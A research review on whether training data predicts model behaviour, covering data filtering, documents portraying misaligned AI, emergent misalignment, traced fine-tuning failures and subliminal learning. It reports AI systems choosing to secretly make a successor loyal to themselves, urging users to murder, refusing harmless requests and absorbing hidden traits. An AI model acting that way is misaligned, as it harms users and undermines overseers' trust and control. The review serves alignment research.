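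In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic used classifiers to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. Their chosen filter reduced the model's accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing would score 25%, this removed a third of the model's advantage over chance. Scores for general knowledge, science, code and prose did not fall significantly, but the results for mathematics were too noisy to interpret.

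Chen, Tucker and colleagues tried to improve their filter by adding a second classifier. They had tested several classifiers on artificial examples of harmful and harmless documents, and the most accurate was a large model with written instructions. It was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used it after a smaller classifier. Unexpectedly, the model trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on hazardous knowledge than the model trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that real web documents differ from the artificial ones used to test the classifiers. A filter's accuracy on sample documents was therefore a poor guide to how it would change the model.

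### How the corpus portrays AI

Developers filter training data to change what a model knows. Tice and colleagues asked whether data could also change how a model tends to act. Web text contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model that learns to continue such text might behave the same way when told it is an AI.

The researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. They trained the first on ordinary web data and the second on that data with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added artificial documents to the ordinary data, describing AI systems that behaved badly for the third model and well for the fourth. The added documents made up about 1% of the data.

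They tested the models on 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers used the other 1,503 to test whether the effect carried over to situations the documents did not cover. They then gave all four models the same post-training, using example conversations and preference data based on Olmo 3's. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The figures after post-training are for prompts that did not tell the model to be helpful or honest.

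| Training data | Before post-training, covered questions | Before, held-back questions | After post-training, covered questions | After, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web data | 44.7% | 39.6% | 34.9% | 29.2% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 30.8% | 24.6% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.9% | 19.0% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9.2% | 5.9% | 13.2% | 9.6% |

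Before post-training, all three changes moved answers to the covered questions in the expected direction, but by very different amounts. The documents about well-behaved AI lowered the rate by 35.5 points. An equal quantity about badly behaved AI raised it by only 6.1 points and had almost no effect on the held-back questions.

About 60% of the benefit of the good examples survived post-training, as did about 30% of the benefit of removing discussion of AI. The effect of the bad examples reversed, so that the model trained on them chose the misaligned action less often than the model trained on ordinary data.

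The timing of the documents mattered too. Tice and colleagues trained another model on ordinary data and added the bad examples only at the very end of pretraining, using about a tenth as many tokens. That model chose the misaligned action 73.5% of the time before post-training and 45.7% afterward, compared with 34.9% for ordinary data. Someone who expected more bad examples to produce more bad behavior would have ranked the two models in the wrong order. The researchers say they have no clear explanation for several of these patterns.

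The kind of document also mattered. In a separate test, the researchers used public-domain fiction with helpful AI characters written into it, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion. These stories reduced misaligned choices much less than the documents about high-stakes decisions did. The researchers suggest this may be because the high-stakes documents were closer to the test questions. Knowing only that a corpus portrayed AI favorably would not have been enough to predict the size of its effect.

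These changes to the data had side effects. When the researchers added good examples throughout pretraining, average scores on seven tests of ability fell from 49% with ordinary data to 45%, and the score on one test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 66% to 55%. Removing discussion of AI also raised the model's scores for undesirable traits on a personality questionnaire, perhaps because it had learned little about how an AI should answer and so answered more randomly.

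The large drop in misaligned choices is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 6.1-point rise is less certain because the researchers trained only one model on each mix. The models chose between two written options, which is much simpler than acting over many steps. Post-training did not include reinforcement learning, and adding it might weaken or reverse the remaining effects.

### When worse data makes a model easier to improve

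The reversed result in *Alignment Pretraining* resembles an earlier finding about toxic language. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text mixed with text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. They raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five points and trained two models on each mix.

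As expected, the models wrote more toxic text when more of their data came from 4chan, at least up to 20%. But after the researchers tried to make the models less toxic, those trained on some toxic text wrote less toxic text than those trained on none. The table shows the average toxicity of the models' text, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method of reducing toxicity | Clean data | 10% toxic data |
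|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instructions in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preference data | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering means changing a model's internal activity as it writes. Researchers find a direction in that activity that distinguishes toxic text from other text, then push the activity the opposite way. The proposed explanation for the result is that toxic training data makes that direction more distinct.

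A model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so many concepts share directions to some extent. Li and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call entanglement:

entanglement of concept P = the largest value of |v_P · v_Q| over all other concepts Q

Here v_P and v_Q are directions of length 1, so the value is 0 if P is at right angles to every other concept and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. If toxicity has an entanglement of 0.5 with informal language, then pushing a model one unit away from toxicity also pushes it half a unit away from informal language. Stronger pushes do more damage to unrelated abilities, but when entanglement is low, researchers can push harder with less damage.

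Li and colleagues tested this idea on tiny models that had to represent 12 patterns in four dimensions. A pattern that was rare in the training data was highly entangled with others, but adding more examples of it reduced the entanglement. They also trained simple classifiers to recognize toxic text from the larger models' internal activity. On average, these classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate for the model trained with 25% toxic data than for the one trained on clean data.

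This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it. Better recognition shows that the model represents toxicity more clearly, not that its direction for toxicity overlaps less with its directions for other concepts. Developers also can't use the explanation to predict how much toxic data is best. With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% toxic data and rose at higher shares, and Li and colleagues say developers would have to find the right amount by experiment.

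Strong steering also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. The average prediction error rose from 2.62 to 3.23 for the model trained with 10% toxic data and from 2.60 to 2.88 for the clean model. Weak steering offered a better tradeoff, reducing toxicity by two-thirds while raising the error only to 2.65.

Tice and colleagues mention this research as a possible explanation for why their model improved so much in post-training after seeing bad examples throughout pretraining. Even if that is right, it remains unclear why models that saw such examples only late in training remained worse than the ordinary model. A forecaster who looks only at the pretraining data may predict a change in the wrong direction, because the effect depends on what the developer does next.

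### Choosing between corpora with small models

Developers often want to know only which of two corpora will produce the more capable model. They usually train a small model on each and assume that the ranking will hold for larger models. *DataDecide* tested this assumption with 25 corpora, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds, for a total of 1,050 models.

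Magnusson and colleagues compared the 25 corpora in all 300 possible pairs. For each pair, they checked whether the corpus that gave small models higher scores on ten multiple-choice tests also gave a higher average score across three models with 1 billion parameters. Results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better corpus about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training a model of that size takes roughly 2% of the computation needed for a 1-billion-parameter model. The researchers also tried eight ways of fitting a curve to results from several sizes and extending it to the largest, but none gave more accurate predictions for the same amount of computation.

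Some tests were much easier to predict than others. For a set of easy science questions, useful predictions took about 100,000 times less computation than training the large model. For a set of yes-or-no reading questions, predictions were barely better than chance until the researchers used partly trained versions of the large model itself. A test was easier to predict when the corpora produced very different scores, or when repeated runs on one corpus produced similar scores.

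Small models often can't answer any questions in a hard test, so their accuracy doesn't show which corpus is better. Magnusson and colleagues partly solved this by measuring how much probability a model gave to the correct answer, even when it gave a wrong one a higher probability. For two programming tests, this raised the share of correct choices between corpora from about chance to 80%. It did not help with two mathematics tests.

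Predicting which of two corpora will produce the better model is also easier than predicting the models' scores. A prediction that corpus A will beat corpus B is right whether A's model scores half a point higher or ten. Close pairs are the hardest to predict, but choosing the wrong corpus from a close pair also lowers the model's score the least.

More recent work has found that which dataset performs better can depend on how developers train the small models. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared a web corpus with a version that had fewer near-duplicates. The original corpus gave better results at one common learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), but the version with fewer near-duplicates gave better results at a slightly higher rate. Using the same settings for both corpora can therefore favor one of them.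 In practice, developers would tune the settings for whichever corpus they chose.

To explain the reversal, Wang and colleagues approximate how one training step changes the error on a test set:

change in error ≈ −η × a + (η²/2) × c

Here η is the learning rate, a measures how well the step's direction reduces the test error, and c measures how much the error curves upward along that direction. Suppose corpus A has a = 10 and c = 40, while corpus B has a = 8 and c = 10. Corpus A reduces the error more at a learning rate of 0.01 (by 0.098, versus 0.080 for B), but B reduces it more at 0.2 (by 1.4, versus 1.2 for A).

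The first term dominates when the learning rate is very small, so the researchers recommend training small models at a much lower rate than usual. They ranked 23 datasets using a 125-million-parameter model and compared the ranking with that of a 1-billion-parameter model whose settings they had tuned for each dataset. When the small model's learning rate was 30 times lower than usual, the correlation between the rankings was above 0.95.

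This correlation is for prediction error on a broad collection of text, which may not be what a developer cares about. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that error on general text correlates poorly with performance on particular tasks. The best corpus can also depend on the task. *Jais 2* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic and English models, compared small models trained on three English web corpora and found that one corpus gave the best results in English and another the best in Arabic. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) found that the ranking of corpora for small models reversed between a test of judging whether sentences are acceptable and a test of tracking a changing situation.

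Small experiments may also miss problems that appear only in long training runs. Matlin and colleagues cite studies of models with up to 9 billion parameters in which unfiltered text became better to train on than carefully filtered text once training had used up the smaller filtered set and had to repeat it. A short experiment would end before that point and favor the filtered text. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) argues that experiments on data mixtures fail to scale because of differences in repetition.

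### Which effects are predictable

The studies of filtering, portrayals of AI and toxic text include eight main changes to pretraining data where the researchers had clear reason to expect a particular result.

| Change to the data | Expected effect | Effect before post-training or steering |
|---|---|---|
| Remove dangerous biology | Less dangerous knowledge | As expected |
| Also add incorrect biology | Even less | No clear benefit, and often more |
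| Remove text about weapons | Less dangerous knowledge | As expected |
| Add a second classifier to that filter | Even less | Slightly more than with no filter |
| Remove discussion of AI | Fewer misaligned choices | As expected |
| Add examples of badly behaved AI | More misaligned choices | As expected on covered questions |
| Add examples of well-behaved AI | Fewer misaligned choices | As expected |
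| Add toxic text | More toxic output | As expected |

Behavior changed in the expected direction for six of the eight data changes. For two of those six, the bad examples and the toxic text, the direction later reversed. This count probably overstates how predictable data changes are, since researchers tend to try changes they expect to work and to publish the ones that do.

None of these studies appears to have forecast the size of an effect before training, and doing so would have been hard. The two weapons-related filters had the same purpose, but one brought its model down to chance on one kind of test, while the other removed a third of its model's advantage over chance. The models, filters and tests all differed, so a developer could not simply use one study's figure to forecast another's.

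Removing facts has the most predictable effect, because a model has few other ways to learn a fact missing from its data. Adding many examples that closely resemble the test also tends to change behavior as expected. General tendencies, such as how an AI acts when it could gain power, are harder to predict because they depend on the kind of examples, their timing and the post-training that follows. To predict these tendencies, someone who can read the pretraining data also needs to know the rest of the training plan, and may still have to train a model to find out how large the effect will be.

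## Why are developers surprised by models whose data they can read?

Developers who run an ablation at least know which effect to look for, but many odd behaviors come from data whose effects nobody set out to test. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built the assistant Tülu 3 by post-training Meta's Llama 3.1, and all of the post-training data is public. Yet Tülu 3 sometimes answers elaborately worded questions about language with computer code, and sometimes claims that Ai2 made other companies' models. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it wrongly replies that he did not invent it.

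*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traced all three failures to the fine-tuning data. Developers assemble this data from many separate datasets, or chunks, each meant to teach a particular behavior. The combined data can also contain unintended patterns, such as a style of wording that appears mostly in one chunk. The model may then learn to respond to the wording instead of to what the user wants.

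### Lessons nobody meant to teach

The mistake about Franklin probably began with a dataset called CoCoNot, which has roughly 11,000 prompts used to train the model to push back when a user is wrong. About 250 of them are about inventions that never happened. In one, the user asks when James Watt invented the airplane, and the answer is that he didn't.

These answers are all correct, but they fit two different rules. One is to deny false claims about inventions, and the other is to deny any claim phrased as "When did X invent Y?" The premise is false in all 250 examples, so they give no evidence for the first rule over the second. A human reader knows which rule the developers meant and may not notice that the other fits too. Murray and colleagues write that post-training data shows that a behavior should occur but rarely shows where it should stop.

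Reading a sample of the data would not have helped much. Tülu 3's fine-tuning data has about 940,000 examples, so a random sample of 1,000 would have only a 23% chance of including any of the 250. Even a reader who found one would have seen nothing wrong with it.

Other patterns are visible only in totals across the data, not in any single prompt. For example, the word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of these uses are in one coding dataset. The table lists some of the failures that the researchers connected to the data.

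| What Tülu 3 does | Pattern in the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|
| Answers elaborately worded questions with code | Formal words such as "elucidate" appear mostly in coding prompts |
| Says that Ai2 made other companies' models | 220 prompts teach the model that Ai2 made it |
| Denies true facts about inventors | About 250 examples deny false claims in the same format |
| Refuses harmless questions about the iPhone 13 | Several examples refuse to give technical details of that phone |
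| Ends answers to two-part math problems with "I hope it is correct" | The phrase follows 93% of such problems, in more than 100,000 examples |
| Makes up the output of a math program it cannot run | In one math dataset, 65% of answers use the program |

The last of these affects test scores. In the dataset concerned, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics, compared with 0.07% in the other math datasets. When the researchers added LaTeX to ordinary math problems without changing their meaning, Tülu 3 used the program 50% more often and got fewer problems right. A forecaster who relied on its score for plainly formatted problems would therefore have overestimated its score on the same problems with LaTeX.

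### How SURF finds failures

Someone has to know a failure exists before they can trace it. Murray and colleagues built a search tool called SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures), which only needs to send a model prompts and read its answers, so it also works on closed models.

A researcher writes a description of the failure, such as contradicting a user who is right. SURF then picks up to five attributes from a long list. An attribute is a short description of a prompt, such as "The query is in Russian." A language model writes a prompt that has all the chosen attributes, and SURF typically produces 360 prompts per round this way. The model under test answers them, and another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails. A score above 70 means a clear failure.

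SURF keeps the prompts with the highest scores and uses them to give each attribute a weight:

w(a) = sum of the scores of the saved prompts that have attribute a

If an attribute appears in two saved prompts that scored 90 and 60, its weight is 150. In the next round, SURF will pick it three times as often as an attribute whose only saved prompt scored 50. The search therefore concentrates on the kinds of prompt that have caused failures so far. It usually settles after 5 to 15 rounds. Because separate searches settle on different kinds of prompt, the researchers typically ran 15 at once.

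To check whether such a persistent search had found only rare accidents, the researchers took the 45 best prompts from each of nine experiments, reworded each one 20 times, and collected 100 answers to every version. Apart from mathematics, the failures generally appeared in tens of percent of answers, and rewording reduced them only slightly.

Some failures were consistent but hard to predict. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 answered no in all 20 attempts when asked "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", even though it could clearly do the sum. Replacing "correct" with "true" prevented the mistake, as did putting brackets around "2+5". Murray and colleagues saw no clear pattern in which wordings caused it.

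### How TURF traces them

The researchers' second tool, TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features), does need the training data. In preparation, a language model writes ten short descriptions of each prompt in the data and ten of each response. Software converts each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings have similar numbers. It then sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 groups. "Informal tone" and "casual register," for example, would fall into the same group.

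Tracing begins with a prompt and a bad answer. One model describes the answer without being told what was wrong with it, and a second picks out the descriptions most responsible for the failure, such as "provides extensive code examples." TURF finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions of responses in the training data and looks up the prompts that led to those responses. It then counts how often each group of prompt descriptions appears among those prompts. The likely trigger is the feature of the original prompt that belongs to the most common group.

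The trigger for the elaborately worded question was "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary," with a count of 831 out of 1,000. The trigger for the claim that Ai2 made other models was a question about who created an AI model, with a count of 212. The second count is low only because the data contains just 220 prompts about the model's identity, or about one example in 4,300.

TURF does not adjust its counts for how common a feature is in the data overall. If most prompts used formal language, a high count for it would mean little. The separate finding about "elucidate" makes this explanation more convincing, but the evidence is still correlational.

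Murray and colleagues therefore retrained models to test two of their explanations. For the inventions, they varied the number of examples that deny false claims and added different numbers of examples that accept true ones. Removing denials or adding acceptances made the models less likely to deny true facts. Every version still rejected more than 90% of false claims, which is the skill the denials were meant to teach.

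Leaving out the CoCoNot dataset also made the models less likely to contradict users in general. So how often a model denies that Franklin invented the lightning rod depends on other chunks of the training data as well as the 250 examples about inventions. Someone who found those examples and guessed what they would teach still could not have predicted how often the model would make this mistake.

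In the other test, the researchers deleted the phrase "I hope it is correct" from the fine-tuning data. The models trained on the edited data never used the phrase, which rules out pretraining as the source.

### Why the open model does not simply look worse

Murray and colleagues also ran SURF on several closed models. For each model and type of failure, the table shows what percentage of the 75 final results were real failures.

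| Model | Refusing a harmless request | Wrongly contradicting the user | Unneeded code | Analysis that ignores the user's other needs | Unneeded math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 97 | 85 | 47 | 100 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 52 | 28 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 39 | 15 | 91 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 9 | 32 | 39 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 23 | 0 | 63 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 | 13 | 12 | 12 | 88 | 8 |
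| Grok 4.1 mini | 100 | 13 | 4 | 60 | 24 |

Tülu 3 has the highest figure in three of the five columns, but this does not mean that public training data makes a model less predictable. SURF's list of attributes came from Tülu 3's own fine-tuning prompts, so the search was especially well suited to finding what triggers Tülu 3. The models also differ in strength. Tülu 3 is built on Llama 3.1, from 2024, while the others were leading companies' products in late 2025. The figures measure how well a determined search succeeded, not how often a model fails in ordinary use. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts, the standing instructions it gives Claude in its own apps, greatly reduced the Claude models' failures.

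The closed models also differ a great deal from one another. All of SURF's final results for Claude Haiku 4.5 were harmless requests that the model would refuse, compared with only 1% for Claude Opus 4.5, which comes from the same company. Other differences between the models could easily hide any effect of openness on these figures.

The table shows that private access to the data is not enough to prevent surprises. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI can all read the data they train on, and they still released models with these habits. Murray and colleagues point out that developers curate each dataset with one goal in mind and may never audit the datasets together, which may partly explain the surprises.

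### When narrow data changes a model broadly

In the Tülu 3 cases, the training data at least contains the behavior that later appears in the wrong context. In emergent misalignment, a model misbehaves on subjects that don't appear in the training data.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The requests did not mention security, and no comment pointed out the flaw. As expected, the model learned to write insecure code, and did so more than 80% of the time on new programming tasks.

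It also changed in ways unrelated to programming. It might say that AI should enslave humans when asked for its thoughts about AI, and it sometimes gave violent or illegal advice about ordinary personal problems. On a set of eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

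The researchers trained several other models for comparison. One group learned from similar programming examples with secure code, and another learned to comply with harmful requests. A third learned from the same insecure code, but in its examples the user asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. None of these models showed similar broad misalignment.

The group with the changed requests is the most informative for predicting a model from its data. Its answers contained the same flawed code, so a scan of the code alone could not have distinguished the harmful dataset from the fairly harmless one. Betley and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the assistant's apparent intent. An assistant looks malicious when it secretly gives a beginner dangerous code, but helpful when it supplies flawed code for a class. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers say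 that large gaps remain in explaining why and when the effect happens.

Someone who read all 6,000 examples beforehand would have seen only code, and would naturally have predicted that the model would write insecure code. That prediction was correct but missed the more serious change. The researchers did not expect that change either, and they write that their early findings "were surprising even to researchers in the field."

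Now that the effect is well known, a forecaster who saw a similar dataset would at least consider it. But they would need more than the dataset to estimate how often the model would give misaligned answers. That rate depends on which model the developer starts from, what else is in the data, and how the questions are asked. For example, asking the model to write its answers as Python code made misaligned answers more common. Betley and colleagues also cite a study in which broad misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples in the training data were insecure.

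The researchers chose the questions behind these rates, used GPT-4o to judge the answers, and excluded incoherent ones, so the rates don't estimate harm in everyday use. The researchers also caution that their tests may not predict how much harm such a model would do in practice.

A model can generalize strangely even when its training data contains nothing harmful. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), by some of the same researchers, describes a model that learned outdated names for birds and then answered unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century. A historian might immediately connect the names with that period, but would probably not have predicted that the model would extend the connection to unrelated subjects. In another phenomenon, subliminal learning, the data has no visible connection to the trait the model acquires.

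### Lessons hidden in preferences

Preference data is harder to read than ordinary fine-tuning examples because the model learns from the difference between two answers. The preferred answer may be more accurate than the rejected one, but it may also be longer, friendlier or more compliant with a harmful request. Ai2 quotes researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, as saying that the instructions implied by such a dataset "cannot be naively inspected, understood, and debugged."

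In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri studied a failure that arose by accident in OLMo 2. After supervised fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model refused certain harmful requests. After training on preference data, it often complied when those requests included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit, but still refused them without one.

To find the cause, the researchers used the model's internal activity, which they recorded as a list of numbers for each response. They took prompts that the model refused before preference training and answered afterward, and calculated the average difference in activity between the two responses. For every training pair, they then calculated the difference between the preferred and the rejected answer. Both calculations used the model as it was before preference training. A pair received a high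 score if its difference pointed in the same direction as the change in behavior:

score = (b · d) / (‖b‖ × ‖d‖)

Here b is the average change in behavior, d is the difference within the training pair, and the score is the cosine of the angle between b and d.

In the highest-scoring pairs, the preferred answer complied with an objectionable request and the rejected answer refused. The researchers changed the data in three ways and repeated the preference training each time.

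| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs, out of 378,000 | 63% |
| Keep those pairs but swap the preferred and rejected answers | 78% |
| Remove all data from four of the 20 models that wrote the answers | 84% |

This confirms that the pairs contributed to the failure. Swapping the answers slightly lowered the model's mathematics score, while the other two changes did not. The success of the last change also shows why it is useful to record which model wrote each answer. A reader could have examined thousands of answers without realizing that a few source models caused much of the problem, but the record made this easy to test.

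Even someone who found the objectionable pairs beforehand might have predicted the wrong result. The same dataset contains many opposite pairs, in which the preferred answer refuses and the rejected one complies. A reader would have had to work out which set would have more influence, and whether something as minor as a word limit would change the result.

Similar side effects have since appeared with other preference datasets. Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* reports that training on Dolci, the roughly 260,000 preference pairs behind Olmo 3, improved models' general performance but made them less robust to some harmful requests. Tülu 3's preference data did the same. A developer who knew these results could reasonably expect the same problem from the next dataset of this kind without reading it. But all three datasets come from Ai2, so the pattern might not extend to other developers'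 datasets.

### When removing the suspects does nothing

Murray and colleagues find it reassuring that many strange behaviors have identifiable causes, since developers can in principle fix them. But they mainly studied behaviors with a distinct trigger. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tried to trace broader habits and mostly failed.

The researchers fine-tuned the midtrained version of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on about 25,000 of Olmo 3's public fine-tuning examples. They studied seven behaviors, including using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behavior, they scored the training examples with several attribution methods, removed the 10% or 25% with the highest scores, and trained again. For most behaviors, this worked no better than removing the same number of examples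 at random. The main exception was refusing harmful requests.

Two of the simplest behaviors produced the most surprising results. Only about 0.2% of the examples combine the word "valid" with words such as "feeling" or "concern." Yet after the researchers removed the 10% of examples that seemed most responsible for the model telling users that their feelings were valid, it did so as often as before. They also stripped the markers for bold text from all the training data, and the model still used bold in just as many answers.

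The attribution methods were of some use in a separate test. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, and training on the mixture produced emergent misalignment in 18.7% of answers. Removing the half of the data that a language model judged most suspicious reduced the rate to zero, while removing a random half reduced it only to 13.9%.

Their best guess is that fine-tuning did not teach the model most of the seven behaviors. Midtraining had already included many examples of assistants, among them Tülu 3's data. Fine-tuning may have only made the model act like an assistant more consistently, and the other habits would have come with that role. A model they fine-tuned only on programming problems supports this, because it also picked up most of the behaviors, including a tendency to present both sides. If they are right, a reader who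 searched the fine-tuning data for the source of these behaviors would have been looking at the wrong stage of training.

In this small experiment, the researchers used about 1% of the fine-tuning data and adjusted only a small set of added weights rather than the whole model, so full training might give different results. Their finding also doesn't contradict the one about "I hope it is correct," because a fixed phrase that follows one kind of math problem is a much narrower habit than a general way of talking to people.

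### What laboratories found in their own models

Companies that keep their data private have occasionally described how they traced an odd behavior. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), its models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the company released GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses, and "gremlin" 52% more common. The habit grew more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

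The first clue was that most of the goblins came from conversations in which people had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. These accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared answers that the models had written during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem.

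The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose at nearly the same relative rate with and without the Nerdy instructions. Habits can also spread from one model to another, because developers reuse answers from reinforcement learning as fine-tuning examples. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found that mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics.

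Inspecting the data in advance would have helped less at first than by the time of GPT-5.5. The original cause was a scoring rule that accidentally favored creatures, and the answers it would reward did not exist yet. By GPT-5.5, anyone who searched the fine-tuning data for "goblin" could have predicted the problem, but they would have needed a reason to search for that word. The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creatures out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy setting.

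Anthropic traced another odd habit to a mistake in its data. Early, unreleased versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) investigated this with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model kept representing the user as a native speaker of the other language, often well before it wrote anything in that language.

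The researchers guessed that someone had translated foreign prompts into English for the fine-tuning data but left the responses in the original language. They later found training examples like this. Anyone who saw one would have recognized the error, so reading the right data could have prevented the surprise. But the researchers knew what to look for only after studying the model's behavior and internal activity.

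According to *Where do LLM values come from*, Anthropic found in 2025 that certain datasets had caused Claude to hallucinate details from fictional scenarios about misaligned AI.

### Explaining afterward and predicting beforehand

Someone tracing a failure starts from a known behavior, but a forecaster has to start from the data and consider everything the model might learn. TURF sorts prompts into 25,000 groups. If there were only 1,000 kinds of response, there would be 25 million possible links between a type of prompt and a type of response. Even if only one link in 10,000 were unusually strong by chance, the forecaster would have 2,500 links to investigate.

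Most accidental patterns in training data might turn out to be harmless. The Tülu 3 study shows that many failures have a matching pattern in the data, but not that most such patterns lead to failures. Nobody appears to have counted how many patterns as strong as the one between "elucidate" and code had no noticeable effect. To find out, researchers could list the strongest accidental patterns in a public dataset, predict a failure from each one, and only then test the model. Murray and colleagues suggest combining their approach with that of other researchers, who search for correlations in data to predict what models will learn.

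Later stages of training make a model's behavior harder to predict. Ai2 released versions of Tülu 3 saved after each of three stages (supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning), so Murray and colleagues could follow several habits from one stage to the next. The habits generally persisted, but some grew stronger and others weaker, and the researchers found no simple way to predict which.

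There is some evidence that broader changes can be predicted. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels studied how preference training changed the values that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 assistant expressed. Before that training, they calculated how the model's internal activity differed between the two responses in each preference pair, and used this to predict which values would change most. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the actual changes. The method required the full dataset, but software read it, using the model's internal activity as well as the text.

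## Can training data look harmless and still change a model's behavior?

When researchers investigated Tülu 3's failures, they could usually find training examples with a recognizable connection to the behavior. In subliminal learning, however, a model acquires a trait by training on another model's output, even though that output has nothing to do with the trait.

### Numbers from a model that prefers owls

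Alex Cloud and colleagues first described the effect in 2025, and *Nature* published their study in April 2026. They took two copies of the same model and told one, the teacher, that it loved owls. They then had the teacher continue lists of numbers and discarded answers that contained anything besides numbers. They fine-tuned the other copy, the student, on the remaining answers, without showing it the instruction about owls.

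According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the student then named the teacher's favorite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favorite. This control rules out the possibility that any list of numbers would make a model choose owls. The effect also appeared with favorite trees, and when the teacher wrote computer code instead of numbers.

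Harmful traits can pass between models in the same way. In another experiment, the teacher was a misaligned model, and the researchers removed numbers with negative associations from its output. The student still gave harmful answers. When a user said they had had enough of their husband, it replied, "The best solution is to murder him in his sleep," which Live Science used as the title of its article.

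Hadley and Gultepe (2026) recount in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that Cloud and colleagues also tried to detect the traits from the data alone. Cloud's team asked other models to judge the data and showed a model examples in its prompt instead of training it on them, but none of their methods identified the trait. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) gave a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, many attempts to guess the instruction behind similar datasets. It did not name the right animal in any of 20 runs, and one of its guesses was that the teacher had been told to act as "a strict numeric puzzle solver."

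A forecaster who read every number in the owl dataset would therefore have had no reason to predict more than about 12% for owls.

### Why unrelated data can carry a trait

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and training changes the teacher's weights slightly. The student then takes one small training step to make its output on some input more like the teacher's. To a first approximation, this step can't move the student's weights away from the teacher's, whatever the input is.

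The proof is short if training reduces the squared difference between the two outputs. Let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. The outputs then differ by about JΔ, and the student's step is

step = η Jᵀ(JΔ)

where η is the learning rate. The dot product of this step with the teacher's movement shows whether they point in similar directions:

Δ · step = η ‖JΔ‖²

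A squared length can't be negative, so the student moves either partly in the teacher's direction or at right angles to it. If the teacher took a small training step toward a preference for owls, the student's step doesn't reduce its own preference for owls, even if the input is a list of numbers.

For example, suppose a teacher and a student model each have two weights, which start at (0, 0). Each model multiplies its weights by the two numbers in its input and adds the results. Training moves the teacher's weights to (0.1, 0.3), so its output on the input (2, −1) is −0.1. One training step on that output, with a learning rate of 0.1, moves the student's weights to (−0.02, 0.01). The student's first weight has moved away from the teacher's, but the squared distance between the two sets of weights has still fallen from 0.1 to 0.0985.

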